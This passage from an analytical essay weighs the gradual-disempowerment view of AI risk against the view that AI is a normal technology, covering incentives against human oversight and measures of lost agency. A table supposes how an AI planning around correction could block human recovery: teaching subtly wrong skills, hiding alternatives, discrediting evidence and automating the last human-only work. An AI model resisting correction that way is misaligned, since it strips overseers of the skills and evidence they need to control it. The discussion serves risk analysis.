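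The two sides disagree less about speed than they seem to, because Kulveit and colleagues do not assume a sudden jump in what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust seriously as risks of ordinary technology. The two sides mainly disagree about whether human supervision will remain worth paying for. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee it closely, and that companies that insist on close oversight will lose to those that don't. If they are right, slow change could even make the loss of agency harder to notice, since each generation would treat the arrangements it grew up with as normal.

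People have adapted to every earlier technology, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and anyone who says people could not adapt to AI should bear the burden of proof. But people stayed useful throughout those earlier changes, and whether they would stay useful this time is the point in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could help settle it, such as the share of income that goes to labour and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A steady fall in human influence on both measures, in countries that were trying to prevent it, would be evidence against the normal-technology view. If companies kept hiring people to supervise AI because unsupervised systems performed worse, the argument for gradual disempowerment would lose one of its main steps.

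### What intent or a self-model would change

None of the five mechanisms requires a machine with intent or a self-model. The Polish detection software only marks spots on a video. Mitelut and colleagues' simulated recommender keeps a running estimate of each option's value and has no goal of reducing anyone's choices. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems need not act deliberately, because people and institutions following their own incentives could be enough.

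The people involved do have intent, however. A company that lobbies against a limit on AI knows what the limit would cost it and tries to prevent it. Even if the loss of human agency is a side effect of its plans, the company will resist correcting it, much as Russell said that corporations protect their feeds. Carlsmith's expectation that people can correct a passive system is therefore most reliable where nobody powerful profits from the harm and people still have the skills to replace the system.

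A machine that did plan around correction would make every kind of recovery harder, as the table sets out.

| What people have lost | What they need to recover | What a resisting planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Practice, records and teachers | Discourage practice or give subtly wrong instruction |
| Interest in other options | A break and contact with alternatives | Keep them occupied and hide the alternatives |
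| Accurate beliefs | Evidence from outside the loop | Discredit the evidence or its source |
| Leverage over institutions | Some work that only people can do | Automate that work first |
| The ability to withdraw alone | An enforceable agreement | Help one party to cheat |

Whether a system has a reason to prevent recovery matters most when recovery would otherwise be easy. A hospital could restore its doctors' skills with a few months of practice, unless the system running its schedule had a reason to prevent this. Once the last person with a skill has died and the records are gone, obstruction by a planner would make little difference, and a machine that reconsidered its goal could do little to restore what was lost.

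A machine with a model of its own influence could also help people recover. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to predict how each recommendation would affect people's future options, and to count any loss separately from the benefit, so that no economic gain could outweigh a serious loss of agency. To do this, a system needs a model that includes its own actions as causes. They suggest starting by checking recommendations against basic human rights. But they argue that the effects of advanced AI will become too complex for people to predict, and that AI systems will increasingly have to make these judgements for them. People would then depend on the system's own assessment of whether they were losing control to it. To check that assessment, they would need some of the skills and independent evidence that the other mechanisms wear away.
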